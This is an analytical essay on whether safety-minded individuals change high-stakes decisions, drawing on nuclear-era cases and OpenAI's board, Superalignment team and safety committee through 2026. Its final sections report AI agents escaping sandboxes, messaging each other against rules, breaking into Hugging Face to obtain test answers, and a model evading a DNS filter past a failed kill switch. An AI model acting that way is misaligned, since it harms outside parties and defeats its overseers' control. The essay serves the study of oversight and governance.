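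The penalty for disagreeing with leadership might be larger at an AI lab. A procurement officer who voted against the president can still believe in getting a good price on printers, whereas a safety researcher may think the company's main product is dangerous. Managers may also exclude a colleague who openly disagrees with them, which would reduce that person's influence far more than low morale would. However, someone who took the job to prevent a catastrophe may work harder because of the disagreement.

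### Routine work and unprecedented decisions

These studies can measure people's effects because the work repeats. The Russian data contain an average of 40 purchases for each pairing of officer and organisation. A lab may have to decide only once whether to shut down a system it can no longer control, so nobody will be able to observe a different person making the same decision.

Rare events are hard to study even in large samples. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but warned that wars may be too rare for their data to show an effect. The later study of assassinations did find effects on the intensity of small conflicts. If 57 deaths are too few to show whether leaders affect war, statistics will not soon show whether safety-minded people prevent AI catastrophes, and evidence about single decisions in crises has to come from detailed histories.

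It is unclear whether individuals matter more or less when a decision has no precedent. An official may have no procedure to follow, which leaves more to personal judgement. But a frightened organisation may hand the decision to a committee or its lawyers, and then the official has less say than usual.

Most of the studies also measure how well people pursue a goal that everyone accepts. Nobody at the Italian agency wanted claims to take longer, and the better managers were better at speeding them up. Placement is supposed to put in someone who would choose a safer goal, even if that meant less progress on the usual one. The study of executives who changed companies is the closest comparison, because the executives differed in strategy as well as skill, but its evidence of causation is the weakest of these studies.

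Finally, the estimates reflect differences among the people organisations ordinarily appoint. A founder who thinks AI could kill everyone may differ more from the average technology executive than any Italian manager did from the average manager, and so could have a larger effect than these estimates suggest. This probably doesn't apply to a policy fellow whom a congressional office picked from several similar applicants.

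## Individuals and inherited norms in nuclear decisions

For several nuclear decisions with catastrophic stakes, historians know in detail who took part, what the rules required and what the other people involved wanted. The leaders of 1945 had no precedent to follow, while their successors inherited rules about who controlled the bomb and a growing expectation that nobody would use it again.

### Stimson and Kyoto

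In the spring of 1945, a committee of American officers and scientists met to choose Japanese cities for the atomic bomb. By its second meeting, in May, Kyoto topped the list. According to historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, planners valued the city's war factories and its population of more than a million. The committee also thought that people in an intellectual centre would better appreciate the weapon's significance.

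Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, that he did not want Kyoto bombed. Groves kept trying to change his mind. In July, when Stimson was at the Potsdam conference in Germany, Harrison telegraphed him that all his military advisers at home still favoured bombing what Harrison called Stimson's "pet city" (*Department of the Army Files*). Stimson went to President Truman and argued, according to his diary (Stimson, 1945), that bombing Kyoto would cause such bitterness that Japan might side with Russia after the war. Truman agreed emphatically.

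The military normally treated the choice of targets as its own decision. Wellerstein (2023), in *Henry Stimson didn't go to Kyoto on his honeymoon*, argues that Stimson, the Secretary of War, involved Truman because he feared that Groves and his subordinates would not accept a civilian's authority over targeting. Truman could have stopped the attack on any city, and so could Britain, whose consent the United States needed under a wartime agreement. But nobody else in the chain of command seems to have fought to spare Kyoto, and a different Secretary of War might well have let the generals bomb it.

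Stimson therefore probably made a large difference to the people of Kyoto. He made a much smaller difference to Japan as a whole, because the final order listed four other cities, including Nagasaki, which planners added only at the end. He changed which people died, and perhaps how many, but did not reduce the number of bombs.

Historians disagree about why Stimson spared Kyoto. Some suggest he felt guilty about the bombing of other cities, and others believe the diplomatic reason he gave. According to a popular story, he had honeymooned there, but Wellerstein found only two short visits in the 1920s, more than thirty years after the wedding.

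Wellerstein also thinks the argument over Kyoto misled the president. Truman's diary for 25 July describes the target as "a purely military one", with soldiers and sailors as the victims. Truman seems to have thought that rejecting Kyoto meant choosing a military base over a city. If so, Stimson's success made him less likely to question the rest of the plan. An insider at an AI lab could have the same effect by winning one concession that convinces the chief executive the whole problem is solved.

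### Arkhipov and submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Washington had explained the signal to Moscow, but the National Security Archive (2012) reports that the submarine captains say the message never reached them. Inside the submarines the temperature reached 50°C, and sailors were fainting.

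The best-known account, reported in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002), comes from Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board. Orlov said that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, then calmed him down, and they decided to surface. The other submarine captains do not believe that Savitsky gave such an order.

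A later version, which the National Security Archive (2022) pieced together from several submariners' accounts, puts the worst moment after B-59 had surfaced. American planes flew low over it at night with searchlights on, firing their cannon. Savitsky thought war had started and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the torpedo officer. Serhii Plokhy's history of the crisis includes both episodes, according to *Nuclear Folly*, a review of the book in The American Scholar.

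The rules for firing the nuclear torpedo are unclear. The National Security Archive reports that the captains had oral instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and holed the submarine. On another boat, B-130, the officer responsible for the warhead told his captain that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* lists three men on B-59 with a say in firing the torpedo: Savitsky, Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov. The torpedo crew could also have refused.

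Arkhipov was on only one of the submarines, so the others allow a rough comparison. American forces also made B-36 and B-130 surface, and neither fired. B-130's captain ordered his crew to prepare the tube holding the nuclear torpedo, but he was trying to impress his political officer and told his subordinates that he did not intend to use it. Two boats are a tiny sample, and Savitsky may have been closer to breaking point than either captain. Still, the two cases suggest that a Soviet captain under this kind of pressure would usually have held back without Arkhipov's help.

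Arkhipov never claimed to have prevented a war. In his only known public statement, a 1997 talk published as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he leaves out his own part. He says the searchlights dazzled the captain too badly for him to give orders, and that once the captain could see again, it was clear the plane was firing past the boat.

If the submariners' version is right, Arkhipov persuaded Savitsky that nobody was attacking them and did not ask him to break a rule. Both men could still accept that a captain may fire when attacked. March and Olsen's theory of role-following allows for this kind of influence.

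### Petrov and the false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker that monitored it. According to RFE/RL, his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command. He told his superiors, correctly, that the alarm was false.

Pavel Podvig (2022), who runs the research site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, praises Petrov's decision but doubts that it prevented a war. The computer sent its alarm up the chain automatically, and at least three command centres above Petrov's would have assessed it. He also says that Soviet leaders would not have launched missiles on a warning alone. They planned to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Before that, they would at most have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the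 forces to retaliate but launched nothing.

Chatham House gives Petrov somewhat more credit, because his report may have prevented that preliminary command. That would have been a much smaller achievement than saving the world, but still a valuable one, because forces that are ready to fire leave less room for the next mistake.

BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* reports that Petrov was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, and that he thought any of the others would have raised the alarm. In the counterfactual formula, he may have had a high d, because he was much more likely than his colleagues to call the alarm false, but a low s, because the final decision depended on many people above him.

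Petrov and Arkhipov were career officers doing their ordinary jobs, and nobody had put them in those posts because they worried about nuclear war. Each correctly judged that an apparent attack was not real. Their cases are therefore better evidence for appointing calm, technically competent people than for choosing people for their views about catastrophe.

Podvig notes that false alarms happened all the time, and most never made an officer famous, presumably because routine checks caught them. A researcher who studied only the famous incidents would therefore overestimate how often safety depended on one person.

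### Truman's two rules

Truman never signed an order to use the atomic bomb, but he let the plan to use it go ahead. *Four Days in May* (Malloy 2009) explains that the directive Stimson approved in July 1945 already allowed crews to drop later bombs as soon as each was ready.

Truman intervened on 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves had just reported that another bomb would be available in about a week. Truman ordered that nobody use it without his express authority, and told his cabinet that he hated the thought of killing "all those kids". Wellerstein, in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, calls the order Truman's first truly informed major decision about the bomb during the war.

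Truman's order grew into two rules, civilian custody and presidential authority. Under the first, the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, kept the bombs, so the armed forces had to obtain them before they could use them. Under the second, only the president could order their use.

The most serious challenge to civilian custody came in July 1948, while the Soviet Union was blockading West Berlin. Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to give the military the whole stockpile (Wellerstein 2025). The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the secretaries of the army, navy and air force supported him. Forrestal argued that divided control could cause fatal confusion in a surprise attack, and that soldiers needed to handle a weapon before they could rely on it. Truman answered that the bomb killed women and children and so "isn't a military weapon". Two days later he told his cabinet that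 he had refused the request.

The president's authority over nuclear weapons was still unwritten. That May, the Secretary of the Army had asked whether the Joint Chiefs could order a nuclear attack on their own. A State Department official suggested that the decision belonged to the president, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs together. In September, a policy paper called NSC-30 gave it to the president alone, and Truman tacitly approved it.

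Of the two rules, only presidential authority over nuclear use lasted. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* recounts that the Eisenhower administration gradually handed the weapons to the military, because new bomb designs made separate storage less practical and officials wanted to be able to respond quickly to an attack. By January 1961 the armed forces had custody of about 90% of the stockpile. Eisenhower also let commanders use the weapons without a fresh order in some circumstances. But later presidents had an obvious reason to keep the rule of presidential authority, since it left the decision with them.

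Truman wanted to restrain generals who seemed too eager to use the bomb. But the surviving rule gives nobody a formal veto over the president, so a reckless president can order an attack as freely as a cautious one can refuse to. Truman probably did not intend this. A lab founder who reserves the final say over releases likewise leaves that power to every successor, including one who cares much less about safety.

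### The nuclear taboo

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a broader norm has also restrained American leaders. She describes an unwritten prohibition on using nuclear weapons first, which makes leaders see such use as wrong as well as risky. The book compares American decisions in the war against Japan, the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the 1991 Gulf War.

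The prohibition on using nuclear weapons did not exist in 1945. It was beginning to form during the Korean War, when Truman's own revulsion and his concern about world opinion both counted against using the bomb. It was much stronger by the Vietnam War, and in 1991 American leaders planned to defeat Iraq without nuclear weapons. Neither North Vietnam nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so fear of direct nuclear retaliation can't fully explain American restraint.

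Some of the best evidence that the norm constrained officials comes from one who disliked it. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, complained that people were drawing a false distinction between atomic and other weapons, and he wanted to break it down. He probably would not have objected to the distinction unless it was getting in his way.

Leaders may have had other reasons not to use nuclear weapons. They may have doubted that the weapons would destroy scattered troops in a jungle, feared that China or the Soviet Union would join the war, or had enough conventional weapons. Several of these reasons usually applied at once, so it is hard to tell how much the taboo added.

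### Surveys and war games

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested how deeply Americans hold the nuclear taboo. Respondents read an invented news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, which the United States could attack with nuclear or conventional weapons. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of destroying the laboratory, while the conventional strike's chance varied randomly across respondents.

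In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino presented survey respondents with a hypothetical war that began when Iran attacked an American aircraft carrier. Respondents could choose to continue a ground invasion that would kill about 20,000 American troops, or to drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender.

| What respondents read | Share who preferred the nuclear strike |
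|---|---|
| Syria: both weapons have a 90% chance of success | 19% |
| Syria: nuclear weapons 90%, conventional weapons 45% | 51% |
| Iran: the bomb kills 100,000 civilians | 56% |
| Iran: the bomb kills 2 million civilians | 48% |

Most respondents avoided nuclear weapons when the weapons offered no military advantage, but about half accepted them when they did. Some aversion to the weapon itself remained, since support rose to about 67% when Sagan and Valentino replaced the nuclear bomb with conventional bombing that also killed 100,000 people.

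These results make it unlikely that public opinion alone has held presidents back. However, respondents answered in a few minutes, without advisers or allies, and nobody would die because of what they chose. An official who had to give the order might behave very differently.

Reid Pauly studied people closer to such decisions in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), using declassified records of 26 war games from 1958 to 1972. The American officials and other experts who acted out international crises in these games were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. Pauly considers several possible reasons, including ethics, practicality, precedent and reputation, so the games don't prove that the players held a moral taboo. Players may also have done what they thought a responsible official ought to do.

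The norm may therefore be stronger among people who have spent years in government than among the public, although the first survey came four decades after the last of Pauly's games. If so, a president who bypassed the usual selection process, in Mukunda's sense, may never have absorbed the norm and could find many voters willing to see it broken.

### Who upheld the norms and who wrote them

Defenders of placement can argue that norms held because particular people applied them at the right moment. Truman's refusal in 1948 is the strongest example. His military advisers made a unanimous request during a crisis, and a president with less horror of the bomb could easily have agreed. The B-59 case is weaker evidence because witnesses disagree about how close Savitsky came to firing, and Petrov's is weaker because several other safeguards remained.

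A related claim is that the norms began as individual choices, made before there was any precedent. Truman's order of August 1945 is a clear example, but presidential authority over the bomb may have developed in much the same way without him. In early 1946 an air force general already expected that the decision to use atomic bombs would "probably" be the president's, and most presidents would have wanted to control such a weapon. Civilian custody depended more on Truman personally, and it faded, perhaps because a rule that owed so much to one person was easier for his successors to drop.

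Many people helped create the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Truman contributed by not using the bomb in Korea, when the only precedents were the bombing of two cities and a few years of restraint. Wellerstein considers Truman's aversion to using the bomb a major reason why Nagasaki was the last city to suffer a nuclear attack. But Tannenwald also credits anti-nuclear campaigners, countries without nuclear weapons and Soviet diplomacy, which made using the bomb politically damaging for presidents who might not have shared Truman's feelings. Without that outside pressure, Truman's restraint would probably have been easier to reverse.

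### Where the comparison with AI fails

Truman could make rules for every American bomb because his government owned them all, and until 1949 no other country had any. By contrast, several private companies in more than one country build advanced AI, so a chief executive who refuses to train a dangerous model sets a rule for only one company, and a competitor can ignore it.

Dropping a nuclear bomb is also a single act that everyone recognises. An AI catastrophe might follow from hundreds of decisions about training, security and internal use, none of which looked like the moment to stop. It is harder to maintain a taboo when people can't agree on what would break it, and an insider who waits for one decisive confrontation might never get one.

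Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed the world what the norm was meant to prevent. Truman himself seems to have understood this only after seeing what had happened to civilians. People who want strict norms for AI have no comparable disaster to point to. Those norms are still forming, so individuals have a chance to influence them, but a rule written by one worried founder may last no longer than civilian custody of nuclear weapons did.

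### Separating the person from the norm

When a new leader dislikes an inherited norm, researchers can test whether the norm outlasts the leader who upheld it. If a lab's new chief executive thinks a safety rule is excessive but still follows it when it delays a profitable release, the norm is probably constraining the decision. If the rule disappears within months, it depended on the previous chief executive. Researchers would need to check that neither the law nor the competition had changed at the same time.

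Records of the discussion would also help. They might show that someone proposed breaking the rule and that colleagues objected because responsible companies follow it, because breaking it was dangerous, or because lawsuits were likely. But a norm may have had influence even if the minutes record no argument, since it can be so strong that nobody suggests breaking it.

War games could provide evidence before a real crisis does. Suppose ten teams led by safety-minded people and ten led by ordinary technology executives must each decide whether to release the same risky model. If nine teams in each group delay, the leaders' views make little difference, and some shared norm or incentive probably explains the result. If only three of the executives' teams delay, compared with nine of the safety-minded ones, then who is in charge matters a great deal. The organisers could then tell half the teams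 in each group that a rival is about to release a similar model, and see whether the difference persists.

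## OpenAI: directors and safety staff inside a company they did not control

Since 2017, safety-minded people have held formal power at OpenAI as directors, leaders of safety teams and members of a committee that can stop a release. Over the same years, the company came to depend on investors, on Microsoft for computing power and on staff who owned shares, all of whom had reasons to want faster progress. Many of the records that would show who changed which decision are still private.

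### A board seat for $30 million

When OpenAI, then a small non-profit, approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, the grant-maker proposed a closer relationship. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million in general support over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the work its money funded.

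Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he had personal ties to the Amodeis and that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers.

The grant drew criticism at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI had plenty of other money, so its real gain was Open Philanthropy's endorsement.

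Karnofsky's seat gave him considerable formal power, since OpenAI named only four directors when Elon Musk left the board in 2018: Karnofsky, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. But no known decision from those years clearly depended on his vote. Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as sharing its values, which suggests that another director might have pushed for much the same things. Open Philanthropy's money probably made little difference to OpenAI's survival either. Without it, OpenAI would most likely have asked its other donors for more, or created its for-profit arm sooner than 2019.

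The best candidate for a lasting effect is a promise in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, still there today, to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A director responsible for safety could well have shaped that promise, but only drafts or minutes would show it. Open Philanthropy also planned yearly reviews and a deeper one after three years, and one of its questions was whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did in concrete ways. Its answer would be the most useful document about the grant to publish.

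### Five days in November 2023

Karnofsky left the board in 2021. By November 2023 its six members included Altman and Brockman, who ran the company, and Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur with ties to EA organisations. On 17 November Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

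Testimony in 2026 points to concerns about Altman's conduct as the cause of his firing, which many people had taken for a revolt by effective altruists who were frightened of AI. The testimony came from that spring's trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman, OpenAI, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the company's non-profit mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). According to Newsday, Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns, and that the directors had talked of "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause. Sutskever said he had been thinking about those concerns for about a year (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, complained that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology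 chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

The directors also had trouble finding out what the company was doing. Robertson and Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, report that Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

Altman disputes the charge, telling the court that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Quartz (2026) reports that he called his removal an "incredible betrayal" for which the directors had offered little justification. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the removal for the next board, concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not prompted the decision.

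The complaints came from executives, but directors with EA connections cast two of the four votes for removal. Those two votes were probably decisive, because the six-member board needed four votes to act and more conventional directors might have hesitated to remove a successful founder. That would make this one of the clearest cases of placement changing a major decision, although the decision was reversed in less than a week.

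Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and the supplier of its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever himself, signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and they would get nothing from it if the company collapsed. Altman was back within five days, and McCauley resigned, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) notes. Toner also left the board.

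The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder overruled them when they used it. But they could not make engineers stay or prevent Microsoft from intervening, so they could have kept control only of a company without its employees. They might have done better if they had told the staff more, but even a full explanation seems unlikely to have persuaded most of the 700, given the share sale and Microsoft's offer.

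At the trial, Musk's opponents asked Rosie Campbell, a former employee, whether AI development required the enormous computing power that Microsoft supplied. Campbell agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She may have been right, but by 2023 OpenAI had organised itself around the commercial products.

The attempt also hurt safety efforts. It left the board without two independent-minded directors, weakened Sutskever and showed everyone at OpenAI who would win such a fight. WilmerHale's full report would help establish whether the board acted on good evidence, but OpenAI published only a summary. Messages between Microsoft, investors and senior staff during the five days would show how much of the revolt was spontaneous.

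### A fifth of the compute

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its task was to work out within four years how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The words "to date" made the promise much smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's computing capacity grew fourfold every year, a fifth of its 2023 capacity would be 5% of its capacity in 2024, a little over 1% in 2025 and about 0.3% in 2026. Rohin, the most sceptical commenter on Shlegeris's scenario, expected ten worried employees to get that 0.3% without any promise.

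The team apparently did not receive even this. People familiar with its work told reporters in 2024 that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. The team did publish research, including a study of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

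The Superalignment team had advantages that few insiders have, including a co-founder as joint leader and a public commitment from OpenAI with a specific figure. But nobody outside the company could enforce the commitment, and it was too loosely defined for anyone to tell when OpenAI had broken it.

Sutskever's fall may also help explain the broken promise, because a team whose leader had just helped to remove the chief executive could expect little goodwill. A month-by-month record of what the team requested and received would distinguish this explanation from commercial pressure. If managers were already refusing requests in the autumn of 2023, commercial pressure was enough to break the promise. If they began refusing only after November, the failed removal of Altman was probably much of the cause.

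### What the attorneys general kept

The Verge Today reported that in September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent body of the board, and that Altman left it. Three months later the company proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. Former employees, academics and charities campaigned against this. More importantly, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose the plan.

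In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned the business into a public benefit corporation, which may pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, lists 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained. The non-profit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards and halt a release.

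These powers came mostly from outside pressure. The attorneys general could have taken OpenAI to court, a threat no employee or director could make with the same force. Insiders may have helped earlier, since the committee that the officials wrote into the agreement already existed.

The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. The size of the request probably explains much of the sharp contrast with 2023, since investors can tolerate a late model much more easily than the loss of the chief executive. Kolter did not say how long the delays were or what prompted them, and a company has little reason to resist a delay of a few days.

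Not For Private Gain also found weaknesses. The committee consists of part-time directors and has no publicly known staff of its own. When the campaigners wrote, every member of the non-profit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two directors who joined in July 2026 run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court that the company "ensures safety" and described the non-profit as a grant-making organisation.

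The campaigners fought the restructuring, so they have a reason to look for faults in it, but they concede that much of the information they want is unpublished. The contract defining the committee's right of approval would show what the committee can refuse, and the dates, lengths and reasons for its two formal delays would show whether it has refused anything that mattered to the company.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

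In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, and were not allowed to communicate with one another. They found ways to get online and to communicate anyway. In July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to their test.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI had missed several chances to stop them. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the campaigners' report adds the advice of 27 June:

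| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not learn of the board or what it meant |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking test | They advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 4 July | Agents overloaded an internal server until it failed | Staff rebuilt it, wiping the message board by accident, and resumed testing |
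| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and traced the attack to its models |

OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Safety researchers had helped create a tool that could have prevented the attack, but no rule required anyone to use it in these tests.

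The people who let the tests continue seem to have lacked information that another team had, and none of this shows that they cared less about AI risk than their colleagues. Replacing them with more worried people might have helped on 27 June, when someone had to judge whether the activity was serious, but a clear duty to report escapes would have helped in May regardless of who held those jobs. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who has to respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

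OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack, but nothing public connects the two events. It would be more useful to know whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about the earlier escapes. OpenAI (2026) has said that the committee received regular briefings after the attack and oversaw the investigation. There is no public account of what the committee knew in May and June, when a halt could still have prevented the break-in.

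### The August pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to concern that Astra, OpenAI's next major model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

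The attack alone is enough to explain some of OpenAI's response, without any influence from safety-minded insiders. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, which had reported the break-in to the police. Almost any management would have locked away the model responsible and tightened security. OpenAI had also paused a different model earlier, after it escaped and posted to GitHub. The company described that pause a day before admitting its part in the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

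But OpenAI went further and paused training on models intended for release, even though it said that no model it planned to release soon had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. An incident of this kind does not force every lab to stop training. Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by its models that July, though less serious ones. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary.

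The Preparedness Framework accounts for part of the difference. It commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level until it has suitable safeguards. *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (ARY News, 2026) attributes the suspension of much of the Astra work to this requirement. Most of the framework dates from 2023, so the people who wrote it may deserve more credit for the suspension than anyone who held a post in 2026.

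The rule explains the first two weeks of the pause less well. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might be Critical. If those two weeks were already over by the announcement on the 18th, as the news reports suggest, the pause began before that finding. Somebody probably chose to stop because of the attack and early signs about Astra, before any rule clearly required it.

OpenAI has not said who that was. Altman announced the pause and said the company had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety (The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*). The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also publicly worried about AI that rapidly improves itself. If both already favoured stopping, a worried employee who argued for it may have changed little. OpenAI also faced outside pressure. More than 1,000 technology workers had petitioned for a coordinated slowdown, Fortune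 (2026) described strong demands for OpenAI to reveal more, and Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026).

Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese business report, quotes online critics who doubted that safety was the reason for the pause. They suspected marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, but the timing counts against it. Investors were already complaining about slow growth, and OpenAI's operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, so a delay was unlikely to please them. Altman did reassure customers that new models would still arrive soon, and said that the pause would affect later ones.

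The company also accepted a continuing increase in its computing needs, estimating that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. This is a different quantity from the 20% it had promised Superalignment, but the contrast still counts somewhat against the case for placement. Two senior insiders with a public promise could not get the computing power they wanted for safety, while three years later a break-in at another company led OpenAI to devote more computing power to monitoring within weeks.

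The rule that held back Astra is also fragile. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain points out that the new document omits the commitment to stop development at the Critical level, and that California's penalties apply to this weaker document. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, but the company could drop the stronger commitment with much less legal risk. The Preparedness Framework also did not specify any safeguards for a Critical model, so OpenAI had no stated criteria for resuming development.

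Minutes from late July and early August would show whether anyone argued for carrying on, who opposed them, and whether the company's lawyers, its safety staff or Altman settled the matter.

### Christiano joins the board

On 9 September Paul Christiano, who was also advising the American government on AI, announced that he was joining the non-profit's board and its Safety and Security Committee. He had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Raj (2026), in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reports that he would also attend meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer.

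In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk that humans permanently lose control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, stressing that these were rough personal estimates. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He fears that AI able to do all AI research could advance algorithms more in six months than the previous nine years had, and that training agents to maximize reward may teach them to evade human control and hide their actions.

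The attorneys general may have created Christiano's seat. Their agreement gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who sat only on the non-profit's board, and he appears to qualify because he is an observer at the company. But the agreement did not require OpenAI to pick someone who expected disaster. Judging by the two businesspeople it appointed in July, the likely alternative would have been less worried and less expert, so the d in the counterfactual formula is probably high. Unlike many advisers, he also has a vote on a body that can stop a release.

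Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI is responsible for a third of Christiano's 15%, or five percentage points, and his presence removes a fiftieth of that share. He would then lower the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, or one chance in a thousand. That would be an extraordinary result for one person, but the risk would still be 14.9%. He seems to see his position similarly, since he thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level will require coordination within and between countries.

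Selznick would have asked whether OpenAI wanted Christiano's judgement or his reputation. The company was under heavy scrutiny, and a respected critic on the board could reassure politicians even if nothing else changed. Christiano made this harder by writing that his joining was not an endorsement and that people should judge labs by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

### A second escape

Eleven days after that announcement, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model had reached an outside company's chatbot. In late September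 OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models, and it resumed training on 1 October.

The only public evidence for crediting the new director is the timing. OpenAI had paused in August without Christiano. It had been strengthening its defences since the Hugging Face attack two months earlier, and a model had still got through them. Most boards would have found it hard to justify continuing after that.

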